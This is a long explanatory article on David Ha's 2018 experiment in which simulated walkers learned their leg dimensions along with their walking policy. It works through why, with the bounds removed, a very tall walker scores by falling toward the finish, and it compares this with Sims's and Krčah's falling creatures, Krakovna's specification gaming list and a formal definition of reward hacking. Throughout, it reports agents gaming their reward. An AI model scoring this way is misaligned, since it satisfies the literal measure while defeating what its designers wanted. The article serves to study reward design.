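# David Ha's long-legged walkers: how an agent that could redesign its body learned to fall to the finish

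## The experiment: learning a body and a policy together

In 2018 David Ha, then a researcher at Google Brain, let simulated robots learn the dimensions of their own legs while they learned to walk. When he lifted the limits on leg size, the search produced an extremely tall two-legged walker that fell over and landed near the end of the course. Ha showed this side result under the heading "Bloopers" near the bottom of the project page. The main finding of *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* was that walkers that changed their legs within limits scored higher than walkers with the standard body, and on the hardest course they also learned faster.

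### The task

Ha used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, here a physics simulation. At each time step it receives measurements, issues motor commands and gets back a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns measurements into commands. Ha's policies are small neural networks, so learning to walk means finding good values for the network's weights. A rollout is one attempt at the task from start to end, and its score is the total reward.

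Ha's algorithm uses only the total reward from each attempt, whereas many reinforcement-learning algorithms use the reward at every step. *Evolving Stable Strategies* (2017), the blog post that supplied his baseline, shows a rollout in nine lines of code that reset the environment, run the agent until the attempt ends, add up the rewards, and return the sum. The algorithm therefore treats a graceful walk and an ugly lurch as equally good if they earn the same total.

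The two-legged robot comes from BipedalWalker, a two-dimensional simulation that Oleg Klimov wrote for OpenAI Gym. Gym is a public collection of standard test environments. The robot has a hull, which serves as head and body, and two legs, each with an upper and a lower part. Motors turn the hips and knees. Gym's *BipedalWalker v2* page lists the 24 measurements that the policy receives: the angle and speed of the hull, the angles and speeds of the joints, whether each leg is touching the ground, and ten distance readings from a simulated laser rangefinder. The policy does not receive the robot's position on the course. It sends four numbers between −1 and +1 back to the motors.

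The agent earns points for moving forward, a little over 300 for the whole course, and loses a few for motor effort and more for falling. A rollout ends when the hull touches the ground or the robot reaches the far right of the course. The terrain changes at random between rollouts, so the task counts as solved only when an agent averages 300 points over 100 consecutive rollouts.

The course has two versions. The normal one is slightly uneven ground. The Hardcore one adds ladders, stumps and pitfalls, and allows 2,000 time steps instead of 1,600, according to the *Bipedal Walker* page of Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. In 2017, Ha tried PPO, a leading reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the Hardcore course and could not get the average score above about 250. His own method passed 300, and he knew of no earlier solution.

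Ha also used RoboschoolAnt, a three-dimensional task with a four-legged robot. Each leg has three parts and two motors. Scores on this task run into the thousands and are not comparable with the walker's.

### Putting the body into the search

Normally a person designs the body and the algorithm searches only for the policy. Ha put the design parameters, the numbers that set the lengths and widths of the leg parts, into the same list as the network's weights and let one algorithm search over the whole list. The project page for *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* calls this list *w*. Before each rollout, the program reads the design parameters from *w* and builds the legs to match. It then runs the usual loop, using the rest of *w* as the weights of the policy network. The legs stay the same size until the rollout ends.

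This is co-optimization, a search over body and policy at the same time, with one score for the pair. A low score might mean that the legs are bad, or that the legs are good but the policy cannot use them yet, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The biped's leg dimensions make up only about 0.3% of the numbers in *w*. There are eight of them, a length and a width for each of four leg parts. The network has 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and four outputs, which makes 2,804 weights, counting one bias per unit. (By the same count, the Ant has 4,200 weights and 36 design parameters.) The leg dimensions still have a disproportionate influence, because changing a leg's length changes the effect of every motor command.

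Only the dimensions of the legs could change. The hull, the motors and the density of the materials stayed the same, so a bigger leg weighed more and the same motor had to swing it. The number of joints and sensors was also fixed, so Ha's network fit every body in his design space, the set of bodies that the search could choose from. This avoided a problem that *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on soft robots, describes as a recurring one in this kind of work. When a body gains or loses parts, a network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs no longer fits it, and training has to start again.

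Ha also kept every dimension between 25% and 175% of its original value. These design bounds are built into the way the program reads *w*. It multiplies each original dimension by a scaling factor

$$1 + 0.75\,\tanh(w_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the design parameter for that dimension. The function tanh flattens out towards −1 on one side and +1 on the other. At $w_k = 0$ the factor is 1 and the dimension keeps its original value. At $w_k = 1$ it is about 1.57, at $w_k = 3$ about 1.75, and from there on the leg barely grows however far the search pushes the parameter. Ha's reason for the bounds was that they usually preserve the intention of the original design. A walker inside them still looks like the walker he started from.

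### How the search works

The search method is a form of REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that Williams (1992) set out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Ha's version works on a population of candidates, and keeps a normal distribution (a bell curve, with a mean and a spread) for every number in *w*. One generation goes like this:

1. Draw 192 complete candidates from the distributions. Each candidate is a body together with a policy.
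2. Run each candidate through 16 rollouts with different random seeds, and take the average as its score.
3. Shift the means and spreads towards the values that scored well.
4. Draw the next 192 candidates from the new distributions.

Each generation used 3,072 rollouts. Ha ran 3,000 generations for the Ant, 5,000 for the normal biped course and 10,000 for Hardcore, so one Hardcore training run included about 31 million attempts at the course.

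Each candidate's score is averaged over 16 rollouts to reduce the effect of luck. On random terrain, a weak walker sometimes gets an easy map, and with one rollout each it would outrank better walkers that got hard ones. Averaging takes 16 times as much computation per candidate, but in Ha's 2017 experiments, his agents solved Hardcore only with it. Without it, his best agent averaged a score of only 220 to 230.

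Step 3 follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the expected score rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{R_1 g_1 + R_2 g_2 + \dots + R_N g_N}{N}, \quad\text{where}\quad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log p(w^i \mid \theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the means and spreads, and $J$ is the expected score of a candidate drawn using them. The number of candidates, $N$, is 192. The *i*-th candidate is $w^i$, its score is $R_i$, and $p(w^i \mid \theta)$ is the probability density of drawing it. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in θ that most increases what follows, so $g_i$ points towards means and spreads that make candidate *i* more likely. The formula adds up these directions, each weighted by the candidate's score, and the algorithm takes a small step along the result.

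For a normal distribution $g_i$ has a simple form, which Williams derived. For the mean $\mu_j$ and spread $\sigma_j$ of the *j*-th number in *w* it is

$$\frac{w_j^i-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(w_j^i-\mu_j)^2-\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^3}$$

In an example with invented scores, suppose a leg-length parameter has mean 0 and spread 0.1, and a candidate with the value +0.1 scores 320 while one with −0.1 scores 300. The first pulls the mean up with a weight of 320 × 10, and the second pulls it down with a weight of 300 × 10. These average to +100, so the mean moves up and the next generation has slightly longer legs.

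The second expression governs the spread. It is positive for values more than one standard deviation from the mean and negative for closer values. The spread therefore widens when distant values do well, making the search range further, and narrows when closer values do well. Williams pointed out that controlling the spread means controlling how widely the search explores, separately from where it explores.

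The algorithm treats leg lengths just as it treats network weights, and it needs no knowledge of physics or legs. Williams described REINFORCE as measuring the correlation between local variations and the overall result, which is a fair description of how the walker's leg dimensions change. If longer rear legs tend to go with higher total rewards, the rear legs get longer.

### What the walkers gained

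Ha trained each version ten times from different random seeds and tested each trained agent over 100 rollouts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten results.

| Task | Original body | Learned body |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3139 ± 189 | 5267 ± 631 |
| Biped | 345 ± 1.3 | 354 ± 2.2 |
| Biped Hardcore | 300 ± 11.9 | 326 ± 12.7 |

The Ant gained the most, about 68%, and its worst run with a learned body (4427) beat its best run with the original body (3447). On the normal biped course the gain was under 3%, but the worst run with a learned body again beat the best run with the original. There was little room for a larger gain, because a walker that already reaches the far end has collected nearly all the reward for forward progress and can improve mainly by wasting less motor effort.

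On Hardcore, four of the ten runs with the original body ended below the 300 points needed to solve the task, as did one of the ten with a learned body, which scored 292. The other nine runs with a learned body all scored higher than the best run with the original.

The learned bodies make sense for walking. In the run that Ha described in detail, the biped on the normal course stopped skipping and began to hop, using its legs as a pair of springs. On Hardcore it grew longer, thinner legs, except for a thick lower part on the rear leg that steadied it, and it used its smaller front leg to feel for obstacles. In another run, the Hardcore walker's rear thigh was larger than its lower leg, the reverse of the first design. Different runs can therefore produce different bodies that do better than the standard one, rather than reliably converging on a single best body.

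Ha's more surprising claim is that learning the legs along with the policy made the search faster, despite the extra unknowns. On Hardcore, the original walker needed just under 4,600 generations to solve the task, about 40 hours on a 96-core machine, while the walker with learnable legs needed under 1,400 generations and 12 hours. That is 30% of the time, and Ha took it as evidence that a better body makes the policy easier to learn. But the comparison uses only one run for each body. The scores Ha gave alongside it, 335 and 313, are each the highest of ten runs with that body, and his ten-run tables list only final scores, not training times. The evidence for higher scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a threefold speedup.

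Later researchers have questioned whether searching for a body and a policy at once is efficient. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over a hundred recent studies, formulates the problem as one search nested in another, where the goal is to find the body that scores best when each body has the best policy for it. Ha's search instead scores a new body with whatever policy the population has at that moment, so a body that would be excellent after some retraining can score badly and be discarded. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism of single-level methods in general, and reports better results from a method that takes the policy's adaptation into account when it changes the body. Ha had suggested separating the two searches into an inner and an outer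 loop, but at 40 hours per walker, training a new Hardcore policy for each of just 100 bodies would take 4,000 hours on his machine.

### What Ha wanted from it

Ha started from embodied cognition, the theory that an organism's body shapes its cognitive abilities. Standard reinforcement-learning tasks, however, fix the agent's body in advance, and sometimes make it awkward on purpose so that the policy is harder to find.

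Ha also proposed a practical use, which he called assisted design. A game designer could use the method to improve an existing character's proportions while keeping the character recognizable. A design firm could add material strength or safety factors to the simulation and optimize for durability or energy use. Ha tried one such extra goal in a separate experiment that rewarded smaller legs. He acknowledged that the method can resize the parts of existing bodies but cannot design new ones, as Karl Sims's work on evolved virtual creatures had done in 1994.

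Sims's work belongs to artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in simulation. Evolving bodies was an old idea there but rare in reinforcement learning, and Ha wanted researchers in the two fields to pay more attention to each other's work. He therefore used existing Gym and Roboschool tasks instead of building his own, because reinforcement-learning researchers already knew how hard they were and could judge the gain from a learned body against familiar scores.

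Ha posted the paper as a preprint in October 2018 and presented it that year at the reinforcement learning workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The journal *Artificial Life* published it in 2019.

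## Why falling over pays when legs can be any length

Ha described his runs without the design bounds in only a few sentences on the project page for *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*. He introduced these "Bloopers" as negative results.

Without limits, the search usually lengthened the rear legs early in learning, and the walker used them to tumble further along the course. Ha then switched to a scaling factor of $\exp(w_k)$, which has no upper limit, unlike the $1 + 0.75\,\tanh(w_k)$ of the bounded runs, and found that this made it easier for the search to find an extremely tall walker. According to the caption, this walker "solves" the task "by simply falling over and landing near the exit". The text above the animation says it lands "at the exit", a small difference that affects the score.

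Ha doesn't report the tall walker's score, its leg length, or how many runs produced one. The Bloopers therefore show that the search can find this solution, but not how often it does. The reward rule explains why the solution is rewarded.

### How the environment pays for movement

The library gmgn, written in the programming language Rust, contains a port of BipedalWalker version 3 with all its constants. Ha used version 2, but the version history at Gymnasium lists only changes to the rangefinder and to video recording between the two. At every time step the program computes the quantity

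$$\Phi = \frac{130}{30}\,x - 5\,|\varphi|$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position of the hull and $\varphi$ is its tilt in radians. The reward for the step is the change in Φ since the previous step, minus a motor cost of at most 0.112 points.

A rollout ends with a reward of −100 for the final step if the hull touches the ground, but with no penalty if the hull passes the finish line first. A leg can hit the ground or lie flat on it without penalty.

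Because each reward is a change in Φ, the rewards for movement add up to the difference between the last value and the first. For a whole rollout this gives, very nearly,

$$\text{score} = \frac{130}{30}\,(x_{\text{end}} - x_{\text{start}}) - 5\,(|\varphi_{\text{end}}| - |\varphi_{\text{start}}|) - \text{motor cost} - (100 \text{ if the hull fell})$$

The reward for forward movement depends only on where the hull starts and ends, not on how many steps the walker takes, which foot touches the ground, or how high the hull is. A walker that swings its hull through the air once earns the same reward as one that takes a hundred strides, if their hulls start and end in the same places.

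Other users of the environment describe the reward in the same way. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which trained walkers on a modified Hardcore course, prints a formula with the same 130, 5 and −100, and notes that the reward puts "almost no constraints on agents' behaviors" apart from encouraging a straight hull and low motor use. (The printed formula leaves out the division by 30. At 130 points per unit the course would be worth more than 10,000 points, whereas Gym puts it at a little over 300.)

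### What a fall is worth

The numbers in this part are calculated from the code's constants, not taken from Ha's runs. The calculation treats the leg as a rigid rod that pivots at the foot, with the motors off and the hull fixed to the top. As the rod falls from upright to flat, the hull moves forward by one leg length and tilts by 90 degrees. The tilt lowers the score by 7.9 points.

The hull starts 4.7 units from the left edge of the course and the finish line is at 88.7, so the hull has to travel 84 units, which is worth 364 points. The original leg is 2.27 units long and has two equal parts.

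| Leg length, as a multiple of the original | Length in units | Points for forward movement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 10 | −98 |
| 1.75 (Ha's upper bound) | 4.0 | 17 | −91 |
| 10 | 22.7 | 98 | −10 |
| 20 | 45.3 | 196 | 89 |
| 37 (lands just short) | 83.9 | 363 | 256 |
| 37.1 (crosses the line first) | 84.1 | 364 | 356 |

With the longest legs that Ha's bounds allow, a walker that falls gains about 17 points for forward movement and loses 100 for falling. The forward movement would offset the penalty only if the legs were about 23 units long, ten times their original length, or about 25 units once the tilt is included. With shorter legs, falling scores worse than standing still until time runs out, which would score about zero.

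At around 37 times the original leg length, a tiny increase adds 100 points because the hull then crosses the finish line while still about 4 units above the ground. The rollout ends there, before the crash.

It matters whether Ha's walker landed "near" the exit or "at" it because, on this estimate, a hull that lands just short scores 256, below the 300 needed to solve the task, while a hull that crosses in the air scores 356. A tall walker that only sometimes crossed would have to do so in at least 44% of its rollouts to average 300. Ha's quotation marks around "solves" don't settle which happened, because he may only have meant that falling over isn't walking.

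A score of 356 would be competitive. In the runs Ha described in detail on the normal course, the walker averaged 347 with its original body and 359 with a learned body that stayed within the bounds. Both lost some of the available 364 points to motor effort and tilt. A falling walker needs almost no motor effort, and a longer leg would reduce its tilt penalty. If the leg were twice as long as the course, the hull would cross the finish line when the leg was leaning by only 30 degrees, and the walker would score about 361.

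Other researchers explicitly required the agent to reach the finish line. *Enhanced POET* (2020) counts a course as solved if the agent both reaches the line and scores at least 230. *POET* chose 230 because, in its authors' experience, that score ensures a reasonably efficient walker. A giant that crosses the line while falling meets both conditions.

The time limit is long enough for the walker to fall to the finish. The simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so the 1,600 steps of the normal course last 32 seconds. If a hull on a weightless 84-unit leg started three degrees off vertical, it would take about 12 seconds to reach the ground.

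The direction of the fall still matters. The code also gives −100 and ends the rollout if the hull goes past the left edge, which is just behind the starting position, so a giant that toppled backwards would score about −120. The policy still has to learn to tip the walker to the right, but that is much less to learn than walking.

The rigid rod is a simplification. The knee can bend by up to 1.6 radians and can never straighten completely, so the simulated walker might crumple and land closer than the calculation predicts. It might also get further by pushing off with its motors or rolling on after its leg hits the ground. The figure of 37 is a rough size for the legs that a single clean fall requires, not an estimate of the legs in Ha's animation.

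### Why the search makes the legs longer

The search moves towards longer legs, even though a fall on legs five times the original length still scores well below zero, because it compares candidates only with each other. At the start of training the policies are close to random, and nearly every candidate falls. Those that fall all lose the same 100 points, so the penalty gives none of them an advantage over the others. Their scores differ by how far the hull got before it hit the ground. Each extra unit of leg length adds 4.3 points, so a walker with legs of double length scores about −88 where the original scores −98.

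This fits what Ha saw early in the unbounded runs. It also makes some sense that he saw it in the rear legs, because a long leg planted behind the hull would tip the hull forwards, although Ha doesn't discuss this.

Longer legs also improve a fall when their length is bounded, but only slightly. Going from the original leg to the longest permitted one adds about 7 points to a fall's score, while learning to stay upright adds almost 100 and learning to walk adds more than 300 on top of that. Without the bounds, the search can keep lengthening the legs until the agent can fall all the way to the finish line.

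The exponential factor makes the path much easier to follow. Under $\exp(w_k)$, raising the length parameters of both parts of a leg by 0.1 always lengthens the leg by about 10.5%. This adds a quarter of a unit to the original leg, or about one point per fall. It adds nearly 9 units to a leg that almost reaches the finish line, or 38 points. The incentive to grow therefore gets stronger as the leg gets longer. Under the tanh factor, it weakens and then practically disappears, because raising the parameters further barely changes the leg's length.

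The exponential also lets fairly small parameter values produce extreme bodies. A leg 37 times its original length needs a $w_k$ of about 3.6. Ha doesn't state the scaling factor for his first unbounded runs, but if it was a simple linear $1 + w_k$, the parameter would have had to reach 36 for the same leg. That would explain why those runs produced long rear legs and tumbling, and why the very tall walker became easy to find only after he switched to the exponential.

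Averaging each score over 16 random terrains normally protects the search from flukes, but it would not filter out falling, because a hull that passes high above the course hardly touches the terrain. A very tall walker that tips the right way falls much the same on every terrain, so its average score would stay high.

### Why very long legs don't simply walk

The giant can't use its longer legs to take longer strides, because Ha left the motors and the density of the legs unchanged. In the simulation's units, each motor can exert a torque of at most 80. Holding one of the original legs out horizontally from the hip takes only about 6. If a leg becomes 37 times longer at the same width, it also becomes 37 times heavier, and its weight acts 37 times further from the hip. The torque needed rises by a factor of almost 1,400, to about 8,000, which is about 100 times what the motor can supply.

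So the changes that make falling score well also make walking impossible. Once the legs are long enough, the search can return to walking only by shrinking them, and each reduction lowers the score until the walker can balance. This conclusion again comes from a calculation with a simplified leg, but the gap is so large that small differences, such as in leg thickness, wouldn't change it.

### The bounded walkers also pushed against their limits

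The search also moved towards extreme dimensions in the successful runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* lists the leg dimensions of the walkers that Ha described in detail. Each leg part was originally 34.0 long, in units 30 times smaller than those used above, so the bounds allowed at most 59.5. The Hardcore walker's rear leg parts were 59.3 and 58.9 long. The upper part of its front leg was 55.5, and only the lower front part, at 34.6, stayed close to its original length.

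The tanh formula makes it possible to work out how hard the search was pushing. A length of 59.3 corresponds to a parameter of about 2.8. Under the exponential factor, the same parameter would have made that part 16 times its original length. (An actual exponential run would have followed a different course, so this isn't a prediction of the body it would have produced.)

On the normal course, the learned walker also reached the lower limit on leg width, with all four leg parts at 25% of their original width. The four-legged Ant's legs also became longer and thinner in places. Six of its twelve leg parts ended up between 168% and 174% of their original length, and nine had 35% or less of their original radius, including one at the 25% limit.

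When Ha rewarded smaller legs, multiplying the reward by a factor that rose as leg area shrank, the search produced short legs instead of long ones. On the normal course, the legs were again as thin as allowed, and their lengths fell to between 10.2 and 11.5, where the minimum was 8.5. That walker used 8% of the original leg area and still averaged 323 points under the ordinary reward.

The Hardcore walker averaged 335 points, which it could only do by crossing the course, since a fall loses about 90 points when leg sizes are bounded. Its long rear leg was therefore not a failed attempt at the falling trick, and long legs are useful on a course full of stumps and pits. However, the dimensions suggest that the bounds determined the final size of several leg parts, and that the score alone would have favored more extreme sizes. This evidence comes from one run per task, and Ha's other runs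 produced differently shaped bodies, so it is a poor guide to exactly which parts will reach a limit.

Ha wrote that his method may produce unrealistic designs if nothing keeps the dimensions within 75% of their original values, and he referred readers to the Bloopers for examples. On the project page, he added that a large ball rolling forward would easily outperform the best two-legged walkers but would be useless to a game designer who wanted better proportions for an existing robot character.

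## The entry in Krakovna's list and the earlier cases beside it

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of examples of specification gaming in April 2018, six months before Ha posted his paper. Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. The list later included Ha's tall walker under the name "Long legs".

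### What belongs on the list

Krakovna announced the list in a blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She had merged other people's collections into one spreadsheet, which started with 30 examples. Anyone can submit more through an online form, and Krakovna decides which ones fit, puts them into a common format and shortens some descriptions. By April 2020 the list had around 60 examples, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website. A copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the newest from 2021. An author on the forum LessWrong linked to Krakovna's 2018 post as recently as July 2026.

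For her list, Krakovna wanted "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A robot that walks badly doesn't qualify, but one that finds a way to score without walking might. She conceded that the category is somewhat vague, and in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that they had no objective way to separate gaming from a welcome surprise. They placed both on a spectrum, with the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 at the good end. The move was unexpected and proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Their example of the bad end was a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. On their account, the difference is whether the specification, which includes the training environment as well as the reward, was right.

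People who hear about a single case often reply that the designer could simply close the loophole. Krakovna has used the list to answer them, and she finds that 50 cases make this reply much less convincing. For her argument to hold, the cases must be real and numerous, but they don't have to be typical. The list can't show how common specification gaming is, because people submit surprising failures and rarely runs that went as planned.

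### "Long legs" compared with its source

The "Long legs" entry is a single sentence about a reinforcement-learning agent that can modify its own body. The agent ends up with very long legs, which means it can simply topple over and "reach the goal". The entry lists "Ha, 2018" as the author, links to the project page, and credits Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, with contributing the example. The column for a video or picture is empty, although Ha's page has an animation of the fall.

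The sentence is accurate, except perhaps for "reach the goal", since Ha's wording leaves open whether the walker got that far. Its most important omission is that Ha had removed the design bounds. "Allowed to modify its own body" also describes his main experiment, in which the walkers walked. *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* reports that all ten runs with a learned body on the normal course averaged at least 352 points, which a walker with legs inside the bounds could not get by falling. Ha's results show agents learning to fall over only when they could change their legs without limit, but someone who knew only the entry could easily conclude that any agent that can change its body will learn to do so.

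The entry also doesn't mention that the fall was a blooper. It gives the paper's title as the original source, which makes the fall look like the paper's finding. The link leads to a long page about walkers that improved, and the one that fell appears only near the end.

Most entries are about as short as this one, but many of them mention what the designer measured. "Long legs" doesn't, so although it is good evidence that the behavior occurred, a reader can't work out from it why falling was rewarded.

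### Sims's falling creatures

The closest precedent dates from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that controlled their joints. As in Ha's experiment, the search changed body and control together, but Sims let it change the whole body plan.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It is a collection of 32 stories from researchers who run evolution on computers. It came out a month before Krakovna's list, and 14 of the 62 entries in the copied spreadsheet cite or credit it. Sims is one of its authors, so the account is first-hand, though he gave it more than two decades after the event.

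Sims wanted creatures that could move over land, so he scored each one on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which turned the energy of their starting height into speed. Some somersaulted to keep moving a little longer.

This score is very similar to the forward reward in BipedalWalker. If average speed means distance divided by time, the creature that travels furthest in the fixed ten seconds scores highest, and a taller creature travels further by falling. The main difference is that BipedalWalker penalizes falling, and only very long legs can offset the penalty. Lehman and colleagues mention no such penalty in Sims's test, and without one even a slightly taller creature would have gained from falling.

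Sims fixed this by letting the creatures fall before the test began. He first ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's center of mass settled at a stable minimum height, and then started measuring speed. A falling tower normally moves forward by pushing against the ground. Without friction, the ground can't push sideways, so the center of mass comes straight down and the creature has no forward speed when the test starts.

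With this change Sims got creatures that crawled, hopped, or pulled themselves along like inchworms. They could still grow tall, but they could no longer use their height as a store of energy. Ha instead left the test alone and limited the bodies. Sims's fix would not work in BipedalWalker without a further change, because a walker with its motors off would collapse before the test began, and a rollout there ends as soon as the hull touches the ground.

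The problem recurred in another of Sims's 1994 projects, where pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube placed between them. Some grew very tall and won by falling onto the cube before their opponents could reach it. Sims then made taller creatures start further back.

Sims's falling creatures and Ha's tall walker relied on the fact that tall things fall a long way, not on a programming error. Two other entries from Sims's work did exploit errors in the simulation. In one, swimming creatures twitched small body parts quickly enough to build up errors in the simulated physics, which pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In the other, creatures knocked two of their own corners together, and a fault in the collision code threw them into the air. Better physics code fixed both problems, but it would not have prevented the falling strategy.

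Like Ha, Sims published his failures as bloopers. The video on his web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

### Krčah's jumpers

In 2008, Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague built on Sims's work by breeding creatures to jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues describe how he closed one loophole and opened another.

He first scored each creature on the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, though, it produced a tall tower that stood still, since its center of gravity was already high.

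Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing, because its lowest block stayed on the floor. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and had apparently improved their jumps nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks for a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air. The foot had started lowest, so the creature got a high score for how high it swung.

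The second score went wrong because it was based on one block, chosen at the start, for the whole test. Under a score based on whichever part is lowest at each moment, the flip would have earned very little, because the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air. BipedalWalker's reward also depends on the movement of a single body part, the hull.

The numbers alone looked like a great success, and Krčah discovered the trick only by looking at the creatures. If Ha's giant crossed the line in mid-fall, someone would also have to watch it to notice, because its estimated score would be almost the same as a good walker's.

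### Ha's ball-carrying robot

Ha had met a similar problem a year before the tall walker. In the 2017 work that supplied his baseline, he trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to carry a ball on its back. According to the entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot learned to let the ball slip into one of its leg joints and stay lodged there while it wiggled along. This implies that the test checked whether the ball had reached the floor, not whether it was still on the robot's back.

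The Minitaur could not redesign itself, but it used a gap that its standard body already had. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require an agent that can change its own shape, though that freedom gives the search more ways to find a gap.

The entry names the author as "Otoro", after Ha's blog, so a reader could miss that he is also behind "Long legs". A third entry, from his 2018 work with Jürgen Schmidhuber, credits Ha by name. Their agent practiced a video game inside a learned imitation of it and found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting fireballs.

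Ha knew this history well when he wrote the walker paper. He cited a paper by Lehman and colleagues for the point that a search over all possible bodies can easily find unusable designs that exploit the simulation, and he thanked Jeff Clune, one of that paper's lead authors, for feedback.

### Press coverage and a TED talk

Early press coverage was about the designs that walked. Gizmodo, which credited New Scientist for the story, described the walker that learned to hop, the one with a long, thick-ended rear leg (which it called a "tail") and the one with tiny legs. It didn't mention the fall, which a reporter working from the paper could easily have missed, because Ha only refers readers to the project page for it. Gizmodo also wrongly reported that Ha had dropped the 75% rule for the small-legged walker.

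In November 2018 Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* covered Krakovna's list and retold the story of tall creatures that moved fast by falling over. These were Sims's creatures, though a reader could easily confuse them with Ha's walker. The article also mentioned a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate rulers in photographs with cancer. The later copy of the list doesn't include the classifier, so Krakovna has apparently removed examples as well as adding them.

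The retelling that did feature Ha's walker was a TED talk by Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness. She gave it in Vancouver in April 2019 (AI Weirdness, *Learning to hack like a faulty AI*, 2019). Ha had thanked her in the paper for feedback, and Krakovna's list credits her, alongside Lehman and colleagues, for the entries on Sims's falling creatures and Krčah's jumpers.

Shane (2019), in *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, begins with an unattributed example of an AI that has to build a robot out of parts and get it from one point to another. The AI builds a tower, which falls over and lands on the target. Shane then names Ha and shows a walker that designed its own legs and got past obstacles. She explains that Ha had to set "very, very strict limits" on the size of the legs "because otherwise", then stops talking. The audience laughs, and she adds that technically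 the robot got to the end of the course.

Her version mentions that Ha had limited the legs and that the walkers succeeded within those limits, both of which the "Long legs" entry leaves out. But she makes the limits sound stricter and more necessary than they were. The longest leg they allowed was seven times the length of the shortest. A clean fall to the finish would take legs around 37 times their original length, so a much looser limit would probably have prevented it.

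Shane also said that building a tower and falling over is how AI "tends to solve this particular problem". Sims's first attempts and Ha's unbounded runs both support her, but neither reported how often it happened. After each changed his setup, the same kind of search found creatures and walkers that really moved.

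## What the case shows about reward design

When Ha removed the design bounds, the agent could produce a much wider range of behaviors, but he still scored them with the task's original reward. Although walking scores far higher than falling on the original legs, an agent with legs 37 times as long can outscore the original walker by falling.

*Debate2Create* (2025), a paper on robot design with language models, points out that a reward tuned for one body may suit another poorly. The walker is an extreme case because the mismatch made failure score higher than success.

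### A definition that depends on the available policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a way to state this exactly. They compare two reward functions. The proxy is the one that the algorithm maximizes, and the true reward expresses what the designer wants. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total that a policy π earns under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

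$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. A pair that ties on either reward doesn't make the rewards hackable.

Whether a proxy reward can be hacked depends on which policies are available to the agent. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Suppose, to vary their example, that the battery lasts for only one room. The proxy is then unhackable, because no single room is worth more to the owner than the attic. A bigger battery would make it hackable without changing either reward,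 because the robot could then clean both the bedroom and the kitchen. The owner would prefer that to a clean attic, but the proxy gives no reward for it.

Longer legs did the same for Ha's walker. The definition assumes a fixed environment, but new legs change the physics. To make the definition fit, we can count the choice of legs as the agent's first action. Each of Ha's candidates, a body together with the network that moves it, is then a policy in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

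Ha never wrote down a true reward, so the table assumes a designer who wants the robot to walk and would rather it stand still than fall. The walker's score comes from the run on the normal course that Ha described in detail. The other scores are estimates from the falling calculation.

| Candidate | Score | Designer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Original legs, walks to the finish | 347 | best |
| Original legs, stands still | about 0 | poor |
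| Original legs, falls over | −98 | worst |
| Legs 37.1 times as long, falls across the line | 356 | worst |

The score ranks the three candidates with original legs in the same order as the designer would, so the rewards are unhackable for that set. Adding the giant that falls to the finish makes them hackable, because it scores nine points more than the walker. A slightly shorter giant that lands just before the line would score an estimated 256, still more than standing still. The giant does not need the highest score of all to make the rewards hackable, and Ha's best walker within the bounds scored slightly higher.

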